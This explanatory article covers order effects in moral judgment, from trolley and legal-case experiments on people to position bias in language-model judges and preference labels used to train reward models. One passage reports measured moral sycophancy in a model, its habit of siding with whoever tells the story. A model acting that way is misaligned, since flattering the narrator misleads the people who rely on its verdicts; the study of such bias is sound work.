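# How presentation order affects human preference labels and language models' moral verdicts

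## What an order effect is

An order effect is a change in a judgment caused only by the order in which someone encounters the same material. Two cases from moral philosophy can illustrate this. In Switch, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In Push, the only way to save the five is to push a heavy person off a footbridge into the trolley's path, which stops the trolley but kills that person. Philippa Foot began the discussion in 1967 with a case in which the driver must choose where to steer, and Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, gave the choice to a bystander at the switch.

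Suppose Anna reads Switch, rates how acceptable it is to divert the trolley, and then reads and rates Push. Ben reads and rates the same two cases, but with Push first. The wording, question and rating scale are identical. Anna and Ben might rate Switch differently whatever the order. But if large groups of people are randomly assigned to the two orders, and one group rates Switch differently from the other, the order is the likely cause. Experiments have found such differences, mostly in verdicts on Switch.

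Researchers can test language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, in the same way. They reorder the cases, arguments or answer choices in a prompt and see whether the moral verdict changes. When people or models compare two chatbot responses, they may also prefer one partly because of its position.

### Five kinds of order effect

A case order effect occurs when people judge a case differently because they judged another case before it, as the two groups above would. The case and the question about it stay fixed, and only the preceding case changes. Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2011), in *Order Effects in Moral Judgments*, call this a between-scenarios effect. Their baseline is the rating a case receives when people have judged nothing else before it. Anna's rating of Switch and Ben's rating of Push can both serve as baselines. They illustrate the measurement on a scale from −5 to +5. Suppose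 people who see a case in isolation give it +2 on average, and a participant who has just rated a different case −4 gives this one −2. The rating has moved from the baseline toward the earlier verdict. Wiegmann and colleagues call this "transfer"; a more general name for the influence of one judgment on the next is carry-over.

Order can also matter within a single case. In an argument order effect, the verdict depends on whether the considerations for or against an action come first. One group might read about the harm an action would do and then about the lives it would save, while another group reads the same facts in reverse order and answers the same question. Giving more weight to what came first is called primacy, and giving more weight to what came last is called recency.

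A response position effect is a rater's tendency to favor the first or the second position when picking the better of two draft answers to a question. If the drafts swap places, with their text and the instructions unchanged, the rater tends to pick the same position again, and therefore the other draft.

An answer order effect occurs when changing the order of the permitted answers changes the response. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) asked models whether to pull the lever in the trolley problem, telling them to answer "Yes or No" in one version and "No or Yes" in another. The dilemma and the meaning of "yes" are the same in both versions.

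Finally, a question order effect occurs when the answer to a question, worded the same way each time, depends on whether another question came before it. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) provides a possible example in its tests of language models on healthcare dilemmas, including one about which of two patients to favor. The models chose random allocation 83% of the time when the questions came in one running conversation and 64% of the time when each question came alone. That comparison changes the whole format of the interview, so it doesn't show which earlier question caused the difference, or whether any single one did.

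These kinds of order effect can combine. In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman had participants judge two trolley cases in random order. They later asked about general moral principles, such as whether killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving them. The order of the cases could therefore influence an answer about a principle several screens later.

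### Preference labels and reward models

Position matters beyond a single comparison because developers train language models on records of which of two responses a rater preferred, called preference labels. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure. A language model writes two responses to the same prompt, and a rater, either a person or another model, picks the better one by some criterion, such as helpfulness or safety. Developers use many thousands of these labels to train a reward model to score responses, so that preferred responses tend to score higher than rejected ones. The language model then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Each label includes the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one, but not which response the rater saw first, so the label doesn't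 show whether position affected the choice.

The two standard precautions against order effects are randomization and counterbalancing. Randomization means choosing the order by chance for each rater or trial, as *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) did for every call to its model judges. Counterbalancing means using each order equally often, for instance by presenting every pair in both orders, as Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) did in *Who Judges Matters*, a study of language models as judges.

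### Flip rate and net position bias

Once a rater has judged every pair in both orders, we can calculate two measures. The flip rate is the share of pairs whose verdict changes when the order reverses. The net position bias is how much more often one position wins than the other across all showings.

In a hypothetical test, 100 pairs of responses are each shown in both orders, for 200 showings. In 80 pairs, the same response wins both times. In 12 pairs the first position wins both times, and in 8 the second position does, so a different response wins each time. The verdict therefore changes in 20 pairs, a flip rate of 20%. The 80 stable pairs give each position 80 wins, because the winning response appears once in each position. The 12 pairs add 24 wins for the first position, and the 8 pairs add 16 for the second. The first position wins 104 of 200 showings, or 52%, and the net position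 bias is 52 − 48 = 4 percentage points. Order changed the verdict in 20% of pairs, but the 52% win rate doesn't show this because most of the flips cancel out.

If the first position wins in both orders for *f* of *N* pairs, and the second position does for *s* pairs, the flip rate is (*f* + *s*)/*N* and the net position bias is (*f* − *s*)/*N*. The bias is never larger in size than the flip rate, and the two match in size only when every flip goes the same way.

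Real raters differ a lot on this. Lee and colleagues had three sizes of PaLM 2, a Google model family from 2023, compare pairs of summaries in both orders. They reported how often each model chose the same position in both orders and which position that was. The other figures in the table are calculated from these.

| | Same response wins both times | First position wins both times | Second position wins both times | Flip rate | Net position bias |
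|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 80% | 12% | 8% | 20% | 4 points toward first |
| PaLM 2 L (large) | 82% | 17% | 1% | 18% | 16 points toward first |
| PaLM 2 S (small) | 79% | 2% | 19% | 21% | 17 points toward second |
| PaLM 2 XS (extra small) | 44% | 1% | 55% | 56% | 55 points toward second |

The large and the small model have nearly the same flip rate and opposite biases. In *JEV versus LLMs*, Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026) report a more recent case. They had JEV, a commercial model that returns a choice with probabilities instead of text, compare survey answers in two separate tasks. Its flip rates were 8.8% and 8.5%, but it leaned toward the second-listed answer by 0.036 on a probability scale in one task, while the lean in the other was only 0.003. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), lists the two quantities as "position consistency",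 which is high when the flip rate is low, and "preference fairness", which concerns favoritism toward a position.

Neither number can be calculated from a response's overall score. If a rater sees every pair in both orders and always picks the first text, each text wins exactly half the time, which looks like indifference. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) makes this point about experiments in which language models chose between texts. Across 27 runs, order decided from 8% to 84% of the items, with a median of 40%.

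A rater can have a low flip rate and still judge badly. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), training a model on moral argument reduced how often its verdicts on ambiguous moral scenarios flipped when the options were swapped, from 14.3% to 6.6%. But a measure of moral sycophancy, the habit of siding with whoever tells the story, barely changed (45.3% before, 44.0% after).

### Random inconsistency, rewording and new information

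Some flips have nothing to do with order. A tired person may answer the same question differently on two occasions, and a language model usually chooses its words partly at random. Repeating the same material in the same order measures how often such flips happen. When Denney and DiGiuseppe replayed 493 identical requests, JEV picked the same winner in 98.6% of them. So about 1.4% of verdicts changed when the order stayed the same, compared with more than 8% when it was changed. This shows that order affected the verdicts even in the task where the net bias was close to zero, but it favored the first option in some pairs and the second in others.

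Without repeats, arithmetic can help distinguish noise from an order effect. If a judge ignores position and picks the response it favors with probability *p* on each showing, its two verdicts disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). At *p* = 0.9 that is 18%, the same flip rate as PaLM 2 L, with no order effect. On average, such noise produces as many pairs in which the first position wins twice as pairs in which the second does. It could easily produce a split of 12 to 8 (20 tosses of a fair coin come out at least that uneven about half the time), but not PaLM 2 L's 17-to-1 split over thousands of pairs.

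Noise alone can reverse at most half of verdicts, as Awuni and colleagues point out, because 2*p*(1 − *p*) is never more than one half. Their four families of model judges reversed 55.4% of verdicts overall, and the Gemma family reversed 78.8%. A judge that ignores content and picks the first response with probability *q* would reverse *q*² + (1 − *q*)² of its verdicts, and *q* = 0.88 gives Gemma's figure. The flip rate alone isn't enough to distinguish noise from an order effect when it is below 50%, as it is for the Llama (47.3%) and Qwen (42.1%) judges.

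In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) uses "flip rate" differently, to mean the share of 50 repeated trials that depart from the majority verdict. The average was 13.6%. Yagubyan shuffled the order of the responses between trials, so this figure mixes chance with position and is not comparable with the flip rates above.

Repeats also need to happen at about the same time as the reordering. On March 5, 2026, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered "yes" to Himmelreich's trolley prompt 30% of the time. Nine days later, it answered "yes" 14% of the time to the same prompt with the answers in the same order. The "yes" rate for the reversed prompt, which Himmelreich ran only on the later date, was also 14%. Comparing the first day's original with the later day's reversal would have suggested a 16-point order effect, although the same-day comparison shows no difference.

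Rewording differs from reordering because it changes the material itself. Himmelreich, for example, replaced "Should I pull the lever?" with a different question, whether pulling it is morally permissible. Wording can have an effect even when the facts are equivalent. Schwitzgebel and Cushman described the same disease program to some participants by how many people it would save and to others by how many would die, which is a framing effect. Rewording and reordering are easy to confuse in yes-or-no questions. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, notes that a consistent model that says yes to "do you approve?" should say no to "do you oppose?". Switching between these questions changes which word expresses approval, while printing "no" before "yes" changes only the position of the words. Huang varied the two independently, because a test that only swaps "approve"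 for "oppose" can't show whether a model is biased toward a word, a position or a verdict.

An order effect is a difference that remains when the information is the same, so changing a verdict after learning something new does not count. Thomson imagines that the five on the track are not workmen but Mafia members in disguise, who have tied the one man to the other track hoping that a bystander will turn the trolley onto him. Someone who approved of throwing the switch and withdraws that approval after learning this has a good reason, and would presumably reach the same view if the facts had come in the opposite order.

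That condition is harder to apply to case order than it looks. Ben has already thought about Push when he reaches Switch, and Anna has not. Thinking about Push may have brought to mind a consideration he would otherwise have missed, even though it gave him no new facts about the trolley in Switch. Calling his shift an order effect identifies its cause but leaves open whether he made a mistake.

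## How an earlier case changes human moral judgment of a later one

In *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996) presented several sets of dilemmas in two opposite orders and asked participants how strongly they agreed with acting, on a scale from −5 to +5. One set began with Switch, followed by a case in which scanning a healthy person's brain would save five dying people but kill that person, and then a case in which a surgeon could cut up a healthy person and give the organs to five patients. Other participants saw the three cases in reverse order. Switch received an average rating of 2.9 when it came first and 1.5 when it followed the two medical cases. Average ratings of the medical cases were negative and hardly changed with the order.

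Those comparisons come from a later reanalysis by Wiegmann and colleagues, who compared the two groups on each case separately. The drop for Switch was significant, and order accounted for about 7% of the variation in its ratings. Petrinovich and O'Neill had instead tested whether order changed the whole pattern of answers across the three cases and across questions about acting and not acting, and they found no significant effect.

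Petrinovich and O'Neill found something similar in a second set of three cases: Switch, Push and a case in which pressing a button makes the trolley jump onto a bridge and run over one person. Order affected ratings of Switch and the button case but not Push. In a third set, of five cases, people on average favored acting in three, but order affected only one of those three. Across the three sets, order affected ratings of four of the eleven cases. If order had no effect, eleven comparisons at the usual 5% threshold would produce about half a false positive on average, so chance could explain one of the four results but is unlikely to explain all four. Petrinovich and O'Neill wrote that the effects "were not always large nor did they always appear."

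In *An Experimental Investigation of Emotions and Reasoning in the Trolley Problem*, Lanteri, Chelini and Rizzello (2008) asked 62 law students in Alessandria, Italy, yes-or-no questions about only two cases, Switch and Push. Of the 35 who read Switch first, 94% called pulling the lever morally acceptable, compared with 78% of the 27 who read Push first. Pushing the stranger was acceptable to 48% of those who read Push first and 46% of those who read it second.

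The 16-point drop for Switch reflects the answers of only eight students who rejected pulling the lever, two in one group and six in the other. If order had no effect, a difference at least this uneven would arise by chance about 7% of the time (Fisher's exact test). Other answers changed more. The share who thought the bystander was morally obliged to pull the lever fell from 34% to 11%, and the share who said that pulling it would be killing the one person intentionally rose from 29% to 59%. Push may also be less stable than its two nearly equal percentages suggest, because with groups this small, a true difference of 20 points in either direction could have gone unnoticed.

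### The proposed asymmetry

Several other researchers had come across the same effect by the time Wiegmann and colleagues reviewed the field. In a study of how people's moral commitments relate to their verdicts on trolley cases, Lombrozo (2009) found that participants judged acting in Switch less permissible after Push. Nichols and Mallon (2006) found a weaker, marginal effect with a pair of similar cases. Neither reported that Switch had changed verdicts on Push. Norcross (2008) described the effect from teaching. Most students say that diverting the trolley is permissible, but considerably fewer do if they have just considered killing a healthy person for organs.

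Wiegmann and colleagues generalized from these results that order affects judgment of an action only when people tend to approve of it in isolation and it follows a case in which they disapproved. Support for the action then falls. The reverse doesn't happen, so approving of pulling the lever in Switch does not make people more willing to push someone off a footbridge.

They also predicted that the effect would be larger if a chain of intermediate cases led from Push to Switch. Push differs from Switch in several ways, including physical contact with the victim and whether the death is a means of stopping the trolley or a side effect of diverting it. A person who goes straight from Push to Switch may therefore see Switch as a different sort of problem and judge it afresh. If intermediate cases introduced the differences a few at a time, each case would closely resemble the one before, so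 disapproval should carry over more easily.

### Five cases in a row

To test this, Wiegmann and colleagues recruited 50 participants, with an average age of 23, at the University of Göttingen. In each case, a runaway train is heading for three railroad workers, and an employee named Karl can save them in a way that kills one stranger. Half the participants went from Push to Switch and half from Switch to Push, with three intermediate cases (Trap, Redirect and Run Over) in between. After each case they rated whether Karl should act, from 1 ("not at all") to 6 ("absolutely"), and they could not change earlier answers. Another 100 students each judged a single case as a baseline.

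The table shows the average rating and, in brackets, the share of people who disagreed with acting (a rating of 3 or lower).

| Case | Judged alone | Sequence starting with Switch | Sequence starting with Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 1.95 (80%) | 2.16 (76%) | 2.16 (80%) |
| Trap | 3.40 (40%) | 3.24 (52%) | 2.12 (80%) |
| Redirect | 4.15 (30%) | 3.84 (40%) | 2.52 (72%) |
| Run Over | 4.40 (10%) | 3.84 (32%) | 2.52 (72%) |
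| Switch | 4.45 (15%) | 4.08 (32%) | 2.68 (68%) |

Push received the same average rating in both orders, but Switch's average fell by 1.4 points, enough to turn majority approval into majority disapproval. No earlier experiment had shown such a reversal. A direct statistical test confirmed that order affected some cases more than others. Push's rating of 2.16 could have risen a long way if approval carried over as disapproval did, so a lack of room on the scale can't explain why it didn't change.

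Individual answers show where the averages came from. In the sequence starting with Push, 20 of 25 participants disagreed with pushing. Only three of them had changed to agreement by the end, so 17 still disagreed when they reached Switch. In the other sequence, 17 of 25 began by agreeing with diverting the train in Switch, and 11 of those 17 had changed to disagreement by the time they reached Push. People who started by saying no mostly went on saying no, whereas people who started by saying yes changed their answers as the cases became harsher. (In one passage the paper gives 18 instead of 17 for both groups' majority verdicts on Switch. The difference between the groups is significant with either count.)

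Participants in the first sequence judged three other cases between Push and Switch. In the last of these, Run Over, 72% opposed the action, compared with only 10% of people who judged that case alone. The disapproval had therefore carried over through all three cases before participants judged Switch.

One result did not fit the original claim. Trap's average rating in isolation was 3.4, just on the negative side of the scale's midpoint of 3.5, so under the stated rule an earlier case should not have changed it. But it fell to 2.12 after Push. Wiegmann and colleagues then loosened the rule to include later actions that people disapprove of in isolation, as long as they disapprove of them less than the earlier action. The exception is narrow, because 60% of the people who judged Trap alone were in favor of acting.

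The results fit the prediction about similarity fairly well. The drop of 1.4 points was 28% of the range of a scale from 1 to 6, while in Petrinovich and O'Neill's first set, a drop of 1.4 points was 14% of the range of a scale from −5 to +5. But the two studies also differed in their participants, wording and number of cases, and Wiegmann and colleagues acknowledge that a proper test would vary similarity within a single study.

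The samples were small, so chance could produce sizable differences between groups. Of the people who began a sequence with Switch, 32% disagreed with acting, compared with 15% of those who saw it alone. Neither group had seen an earlier case, so their judgments should have been similar, and the 17-point gap presumably reflects who happened to be in each group. The effect of starting with Push was about twice as large, at 36 points, but smaller differences between the table's columns mean little.

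Wiegmann and colleagues point out two artificial features of their procedure. Participants had to commit to a verdict on each case before seeing the next, whereas someone thinking through a moral problem can look at several cases first. The cases also always became steadily milder or steadily harsher, so the experiment doesn't show how a mixed sequence would affect verdicts. All the participants were laypeople, although Schwitzgebel and Cushman have found that order shifts professional philosophers' verdicts no less than other people's.

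### The Loop case

Thomson's Loop case falls between Switch and Push, so it should be a good test of whether disapproval carries over and approval does not. As in Switch, someone can redirect the trolley onto a second track where one person is standing. But this track bends back toward the five, so the trolley would still kill them if it did not hit the one person and stop. Loop therefore resembles Switch in what the agent does, and Push in that the victim's body must stop the trolley. Thomson used Loop to argue against the doctrine of double effect, which holds that causing a death as a side effect of doing good can be permissible when causing it as a means would not be.

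Liao, Wiegmann and colleagues (2011), in *Putting the Trolley in Order*, found that verdicts on Loop depend on the case that people consider before it. More participants agreed that redirecting the trolley was permissible when Loop followed Switch than when it followed Push. (Their version of Push involved no shoving: a button moves a platform that carries the bystander into the trolley's path.)

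This is a case order effect, but it has more than one possible explanation. Push may have lowered support for acting in Loop, as the asymmetry predicts. Switch may have raised it, which the asymmetry rules out, or both may have happened. A third group that judged Loop first would show which explanation is right, whereas comparing Loop after Switch with Loop after Push gives only the difference between the two. Suppose 60% approve of acting in Loop after Switch and 40% after Push. If 60% of people who judge Loop first also approve, only Push had an effect. If 50% do, Switch raised approval and Push lowered it, so the asymmetry fails for Loop.

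### Reasons for and against acting

An earlier case might change people's verdict on a later one without changing what they think counts for or against acting. For example, someone could keep believing that saving five lives counts in favor of diverting the trolley and that killing one person counts against it, but change their mind about which matters more. Andow (2019), in *Are intuitions about moral relevance susceptible to framing effects?*, tested this in three online experiments with a total of 866 British participants, who saw two trolley cases and rated their agreement with statements about what counted for or against acting.

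Judging Push first lowered agreement that saving five people counted in favor of acting in Switch. In the first experiment, agreement was 82% when Switch came first and 69% when it followed Push. The corresponding figures were 90% and 78% in the second experiment, and 93% and 75% in the third. The difference in the second experiment, which had smaller groups, was not significant. The wording was clearest in the third experiment, where participants judged only whether saving the five was "at least one moral reason" to act.

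After Push, people were slightly less likely to count the bystander's death against acting in Switch in the first two experiments (66% against 71%, and 70% against 73%) and significantly less likely in the third (78% against 90%). If disapproval had simply carried over from Push, they should have been more likely to do so. Results for Loop were weaker, though people were again somewhat less likely to count the five lives in favor of acting if they had seen Push first rather than Switch.

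Andow describes the effects as mostly small and inconsistent, and argues that critics who think judgments about reasons are as unstable as verdicts must now produce better evidence. The effect in the third experiment doesn't seem small, since its 18-point difference is larger than the one Lanteri and colleagues found in verdicts. But although the earlier case changed how many people recognized a reason, most people in every group still agreed with both statements.

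### Pairs of legal cases

Most of these experiments used variations on the trolley story, which is an unusual kind of case. *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* (Troop and Lagnado, 2025) tested legal disputes instead, with 1,023 participants across five studies. The first three studies varied which cases people had judged beforehand, while the last two gave everyone a single case and tested possible explanations for order effects.

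In the first study, 199 British adults imagined being a judge. A hospital patient wants to end his life and donate his organs to two people who will otherwise die, and he and the hospital ask the court whether he may lawfully do so at the hospital. He has multiple sclerosis in one version and long-term depression in the other. Participants granted or refused the application and rated its acceptability from 0 to 100.

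In the second study, participants acted as jurors in scenarios based on the 1884 English case *R v Dudley and Stephens*, in which shipwrecked sailors killed and ate a cabin boy. In the "apprentice" version, the captain and the mate of a three-man crew secretly agree to kill the apprentice, and do so after he falls asleep. In the "captain" version, all three agree to draw lots, the captain loses, and he lets the others kill him. The survivors argue that their circumstances left them no choice, a defense known as duress of circumstances. Participants gave a verdict and rated how reasonable that defense was from 0 to 100.

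| Case | Rating when judged first | Rating when judged second | Refused or found guilty when judged first | Refused or found guilty when judged second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple sclerosis | 57.9 | 43.4 | 38% | 61% |
| Depression | 32.8 | 27.2 | 79% | 91% |
| Captain | 69.3 | 64.4 | 37% | 48% |
| Apprentice | 51.5 | 36.2 | 71% | 82% |

The first study's results resemble those of the trolley experiments. People were harsher on the patient with multiple sclerosis if they had already considered the patient with depression. Most granted his application when his case came first, but most refused it when it came second. The average rating of the depression case fell by less than six points, which was not significant.

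In the second study the pattern reversed. Ratings of the captain case, which people judged more leniently, changed little when it followed the apprentice case. But people judged the killing of the apprentice more harshly if they had first judged the killing of the captain. Their rating moved away from the earlier verdict, the opposite of carry-over. Troop and Lagnado's second peer reviewer suggested that this was a contrast effect, in which a fairer way of choosing the victim makes the unfair one look worse.

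The third study, with 300 participants, replicated that result. On a scale from 1 to 7, people who judged only the apprentice case rated the reasonableness of the sailors' conduct 3.05, and people who had judged the captain case first rated it about 0.74 lower. Guilty verdicts rose from 71% to 92%. This is the best evidence that the reversal in the second study was not due to chance, particularly for verdicts, since their increase in that study had fallen just short of significance.

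The apprentice results contradict the proposed asymmetry. Most people who judged the apprentice case first convicted the sailors, so they did not approve of the action. In the case before it, most people acquitted. The looser version of the rule also fails, because it still requires people to judge the earlier case more harshly than the later one. The asymmetry may still describe sequences of trolley cases, but it does not hold for moral and legal cases in general.

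Troop and Lagnado retain a weaker claim, that order changes judgments of one case in each pair while judgments of the other stay stable. The verdicts in their studies make even that doubtful. In the second study, guilty verdicts rose by about 10 points for the captain and 11 for the apprentice, and neither increase was significant. In the first study, refusals in the supposedly stable depression case rose by 12 points, which was significant. The ratings show a clearer difference between the cases, but a significant change in one case and a non-significant change in another don't establish that the changes differ. In the sailor cases, the 95% confidence interval for the change in ratings runs from a drop of about 7 points to a drop of about 24 for the apprentice, and from a rise of 3 to a drop of 13 for the captain, so the intervals overlap.

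The studies also don't show whether legal framing makes a difference, because every participant received a legal version and no group judged the same stories as purely moral questions. The experimenters also didn't test the effect of telling participants that their first decision would bind them in the second. In the second study, 88% of participants preferred deciding each case on its own merits to treating similar cases the same. That suggests few thought of their first verdict as a precedent, and 61% said the first case had not influenced them.

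Precedent matters to Troop and Lagnado because it could carry an order effect into later cases. Courts in common-law systems often follow earlier decisions even when they would have decided differently. If the order in which two cases reach a court changes the first ruling on a question, later courts may repeat that ruling many times. The experiments do not test this, and nearly all the participants were laypeople without a judge's training or a jury's chance to deliberate.

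People judged all four cases in the table above more harshly, on both measures, when the cases came second. The significant changes in verdicts on Switch were also toward harsher judgment. People may simply become stricter after their first decision, whatever it was about. The Göttingen experiment is evidence against this as a general rule, because its participants judged Push no more harshly at the end of five cases than at the beginning. But in the legal studies, everyone who judged a case second had just judged its counterpart. Giving another group an unrelated case first would show how much of the added severity comes from the content of the earlier case and how much from having already made a decision.

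## Explanations of the effect of case order

Any explanation of the trolley results has to account for why presenting Push first lowers ratings of Switch, while presenting Switch first hardly changes ratings of Push. Some of the mechanisms psychologists have proposed would, on their own, make each case affect ratings of the other. Contrast would raise ratings of Switch after Push, because diverting a trolley should look better to someone who has just imagined pushing a man off a bridge.

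### Lingering emotion

In 2001, Joshua Greene and colleagues found that cases like Push were more likely than cases like Switch to activate brain regions associated with emotion. *Sacrificing objects instead of persons* (Mihailov, Hannikainen and Wiegmann, 2023) describes how this could produce an order effect. Imagining the push arouses aversion, which hasn't faded when people reach Switch, so diverting the trolley also feels wrong. In the opposite order, people start by calmly weighing five lives against one, and Push then arouses the usual aversion despite this calculation.

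If a lingering bad feeling is enough to lower ratings of Switch, other upsetting material should lower them too. Wiegmann and Okan (2012) tested this in *Order Effects in Moral Judgment* with two stories, one about incest between siblings and one about a couple who neglected their baby while raising a virtual child in an online game. Participants rated whether to act in Switch on a scale from 1 to 6. The average was 4.02 among people who saw only Switch and 3.28 among those who had judged Push first. Reading either story beforehand made no detectable difference to the ratings.

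Another of their experiments makes it unlikely that the stories simply aroused disgust or pity, with only the particular horror of Push carrying over. In one version of Push, the push kills the man and saves nobody, which should be at least as upsetting as the original. People rated Switch 4.26 after this version and 4.40 when they judged it alone, a difference that was not significant. Ratings of Switch did fall after versions in which the push saves three people or a hundred. They also fell, though by less, after a story in which a doctor can save three patients by taking a healthy person's organs. So a horrible earlier case wasn't enough to lower the ratings, and it apparently had to involve trading one life for others.

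Wiegmann and Okan did not measure what participants felt. But two studies from 2013, one of which asked people to report their emotions, found no difference in emotional involvement between Switch and Push. If that is right, the emotional explanation depends on a difference that does not exist.

### Consistency with an earlier verdict

One explanation is that people adjust their second verdict so that it doesn't seem to contradict their first. Someone who has condemned one act that kills one person to save five may be reluctant to approve of another such act. But someone who has approved of diverting the trolley has the same reason to approve of pushing someone into its path, so a desire for consistency should change verdicts in both orders.

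Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggested in 2012 that the pressure is unequal because the verdicts differ in strength. People feel strongly that pushing the man is wrong, partly because emotion supports that verdict, and feel less strongly that diverting the trolley is right. When the two verdicts conflict, people change the weaker one. Emotion can therefore contribute to the order effect without lingering, by making one verdict harder to change.

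Wiegmann and Waldmann (2014), in *Transfer effects between moral dilemmas*, tested a version of this idea by raising the number of people saved from three to 1,000, which made participants more favorable to acting in both cases. When presented first, Push averaged 3.08 on a scale from 1 to 6, fairly close to the midpoint of 3.5, and Switch averaged 4.94. If the more confident verdict influences the less confident one, Switch should now have changed ratings of Push. Instead, ratings of Switch fell to 3.66 after Push, while ratings of Push showed only a nonsignificant rise to 3.37 after Switch.

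Wiegmann and Waldmann take this to refute the confidence explanation, but they inferred confidence from average ratings. An average near the midpoint can come from many unsure people or from people who are sure of opposite answers. The ratings of Push had a standard deviation of 1.69, close to the 1.71 that would result if equal numbers of people had chosen each of the six points. Some participants may therefore have been very sure that pushing was wrong even with 1,000 lives at stake.

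A desire for consistency may affect people's judgments even when they haven't stated a first verdict. Some participants in Wiegmann and Okan's study read Push or the organ story without judging it, and they rated Switch about the same as participants who had judged the earlier case. This is evidence against the idea that people are defending an answer they have already given, although those who only read the earlier case may have judged it silently.

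Wiegmann and Okan also tried to make approval of Switch carry over to later cases. They asked 35 students to justify their verdict on Switch before judging four increasingly harsh cases. In another experiment, they tried to bring the principle of saving the greater number to mind by having students first consider two trains, one threatening one person and the other three, with time to divert only one train. Neither procedure changed later ratings. Perhaps principles don't cause the order effect, or perhaps "save the greater number" is too weak to compete with "do not kill".

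A social motive could also explain why the pressure acts in only one direction. In *Reluctance to Downplay Harm*, a conference poster, Geiser, Silver and Small (2022) asked people to rate from 0 to 10 how severely the comedian Louis CK and the film producer Harvey Weinstein should be punished for their sexual misconduct. Participants gave Louis CK 4.9 when they judged him first and 5.5 when they judged him after Weinstein. They gave Weinstein 7.6 when he came first and 7.8 when he came second. The share who gave both men the same punishment rose from 6% when Louis CK came first to 17% when Weinstein did.

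Geiser and colleagues argue that people are reluctant to lower their condemnation after judging something worse because doing so can look like making light of harm, a risk they don't run when raising it. *Reluctance to Downplay* (*Psychological Science*) reports the same asymmetry across seven experiments with 6,075 American adults. The asymmetry was larger for judgments that reflected on the participant's own moral character.

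In the trolley cases, this would explain why people can approve of Switch and then condemn Push without embarrassment, but hesitate to approve of Switch after condemning Push. It doesn't easily explain the results for the version of Push that saves nobody. Participants who saw that version first should have been especially reluctant to seem lenient after a pointless killing, yet they rated Switch about as favorably as people who had seen no earlier case.

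### Causal model theory

Wiegmann and Waldmann propose that the first case directs attention to one part of the second. In their theory, the causes and effects in Push form a chain, in which the push kills the man and his body stops the trolley, which saves the people on the track. In Switch, they form a fork, because diverting the trolley saves the people on the main track and, separately, kills the person on the side track. Everyone in Switch would therefore live if the trolley broke down just after the junction, whereas the people on the track in Push would die if something prevented the man from being hit.

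People who judge Switch first mostly approve of it, and Wiegmann and Waldmann take this to mean that these people are attending to the path from the lever to the rescue. People who judge Push first mostly disapprove of it, so they are presumably attending to the path from the push to the man's death.

Someone who reads Push and then Switch comes to Switch still focused on an act that leads to a death, and looks for the corresponding part of the new case. They find it in the causal path from pulling the lever to the death of the person on the side track, which doesn't include the rescue. They give this path the attention they would normally give the rescue, so diverting the trolley looks more like killing and they rate it lower.

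In the opposite order, the person's attention is on an act that leads to a rescue. To see Push as a simple case of saving people, they would need to find a path from the act to the rescue that leaves out the death. There is no such path, because the man's death is how the rescue happens, so they judge Push as they would have anyway.

The theory therefore predicts an order effect only when the second case contains a separate path like the one that drew attention in the first, and when people judge the two cases differently in isolation. It doesn't explain why those judgments differ, and emotion could contribute to the difference.

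To distinguish their theory from its rivals, Wiegmann and Waldmann invented a case called PosPush. A train is heading for three people whose bodies would stop it before it reached a fourth person farther along. Someone can push the three off the track, but the train will then kill the fourth. As in Push, the rescue and the death are linked in a causal chain, but here the rescue comes first and leads to the death. Most people approve of the push. The table shows average ratings from four of the experiments, each using one pair of cases or one set of pairs.

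| Cases paired | Case rated | Rating when first | Rating when second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push and Switch | Push | 2.40 | 2.45 |
| | Switch | 4.40 | 3.51 |
| PosPush and Switch | PosPush | 4.87 | 4.75 |
| | Switch | 4.28 | 4.69 |
| Push and PosPush | Push | 2.08 | 2.20 |
| | PosPush | 4.27 | 4.34 |
| Stories without trolleys | Chains | 2.60 | 2.69 |
| | Forks | 3.87 | 3.33 |

The third pair, Push and PosPush, is the most informative. Both cases involve shoving people and they received very different ratings, but neither affected the other's ratings. If lingering emotion or a desire for consistency caused the order effect, judging Push first should have lowered ratings of PosPush. The strength of the verdicts doesn't easily explain the result either, since people who judged PosPush first approved of it no more than others approved of Switch. The experiment was also large enough to detect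 a sizable effect, since the 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published figures, rules out a drop in PosPush of more than about 0.4 points, compared with the 0.9-point drop in Switch.

In the second pair, ratings of Switch rose by 0.4 points after PosPush, which suggests that approval can carry over if the second case is a fork. This contradicts the earlier rule that only disapproval spreads, but the evidence is weak because the rise was significant only on a one-sided test. Wiegmann and Waldmann justify that test by pointing out that they had predicted a small rise.

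The last pair in the table is based on chain and fork versions of three new stories. In one, three people are trapped in a burning building. A bystander can use an injured man as a battering ram to clear the exit (a chain) or press a button that removes the oxygen from the hallway, which puts out the fire but suffocates the man (a fork). The other stories involved a shark attack and poisonous gas in a hospital. Participants saw one chain and one fork, either from the same story or from different ones.

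Only the forks' ratings changed with order, falling by about 0.55 points when the earlier case came from the same story and about 0.54 when it came from a different one. This is good evidence that surface details matter little, although Wiegmann and Okan had found a weaker effect from the organ story than from Push.

In a further experiment, participants rated each act from 1 ("a clear case of killing") to 6 ("a clear case of saving"). Switch scored 3.95 when it came before Push and 3.13 when it came after, while Push scored about 2.5 in both orders. This is the shift in attention that the theory describes, but the result doesn't show that the shift causes the harsher verdict. Participants may instead have rated Switch closer to killing because they had already come to disapprove of diverting the trolley.

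Two other results fit the theory badly. Ratings of Switch didn't fall after a version of Push that saves nobody, even though that version still contains a path from the push to the man's death that people could map onto Switch. Wiegmann and Waldmann limit their theory to dilemmas, and a killing with no benefit is hardly a dilemma, but the mapping doesn't seem to require one. Andow also found that people were less likely to count the bystander's death against acting in Switch after they had seen Push, whereas the theory implies that Push should have drawn their attention to that death.

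### Contrast

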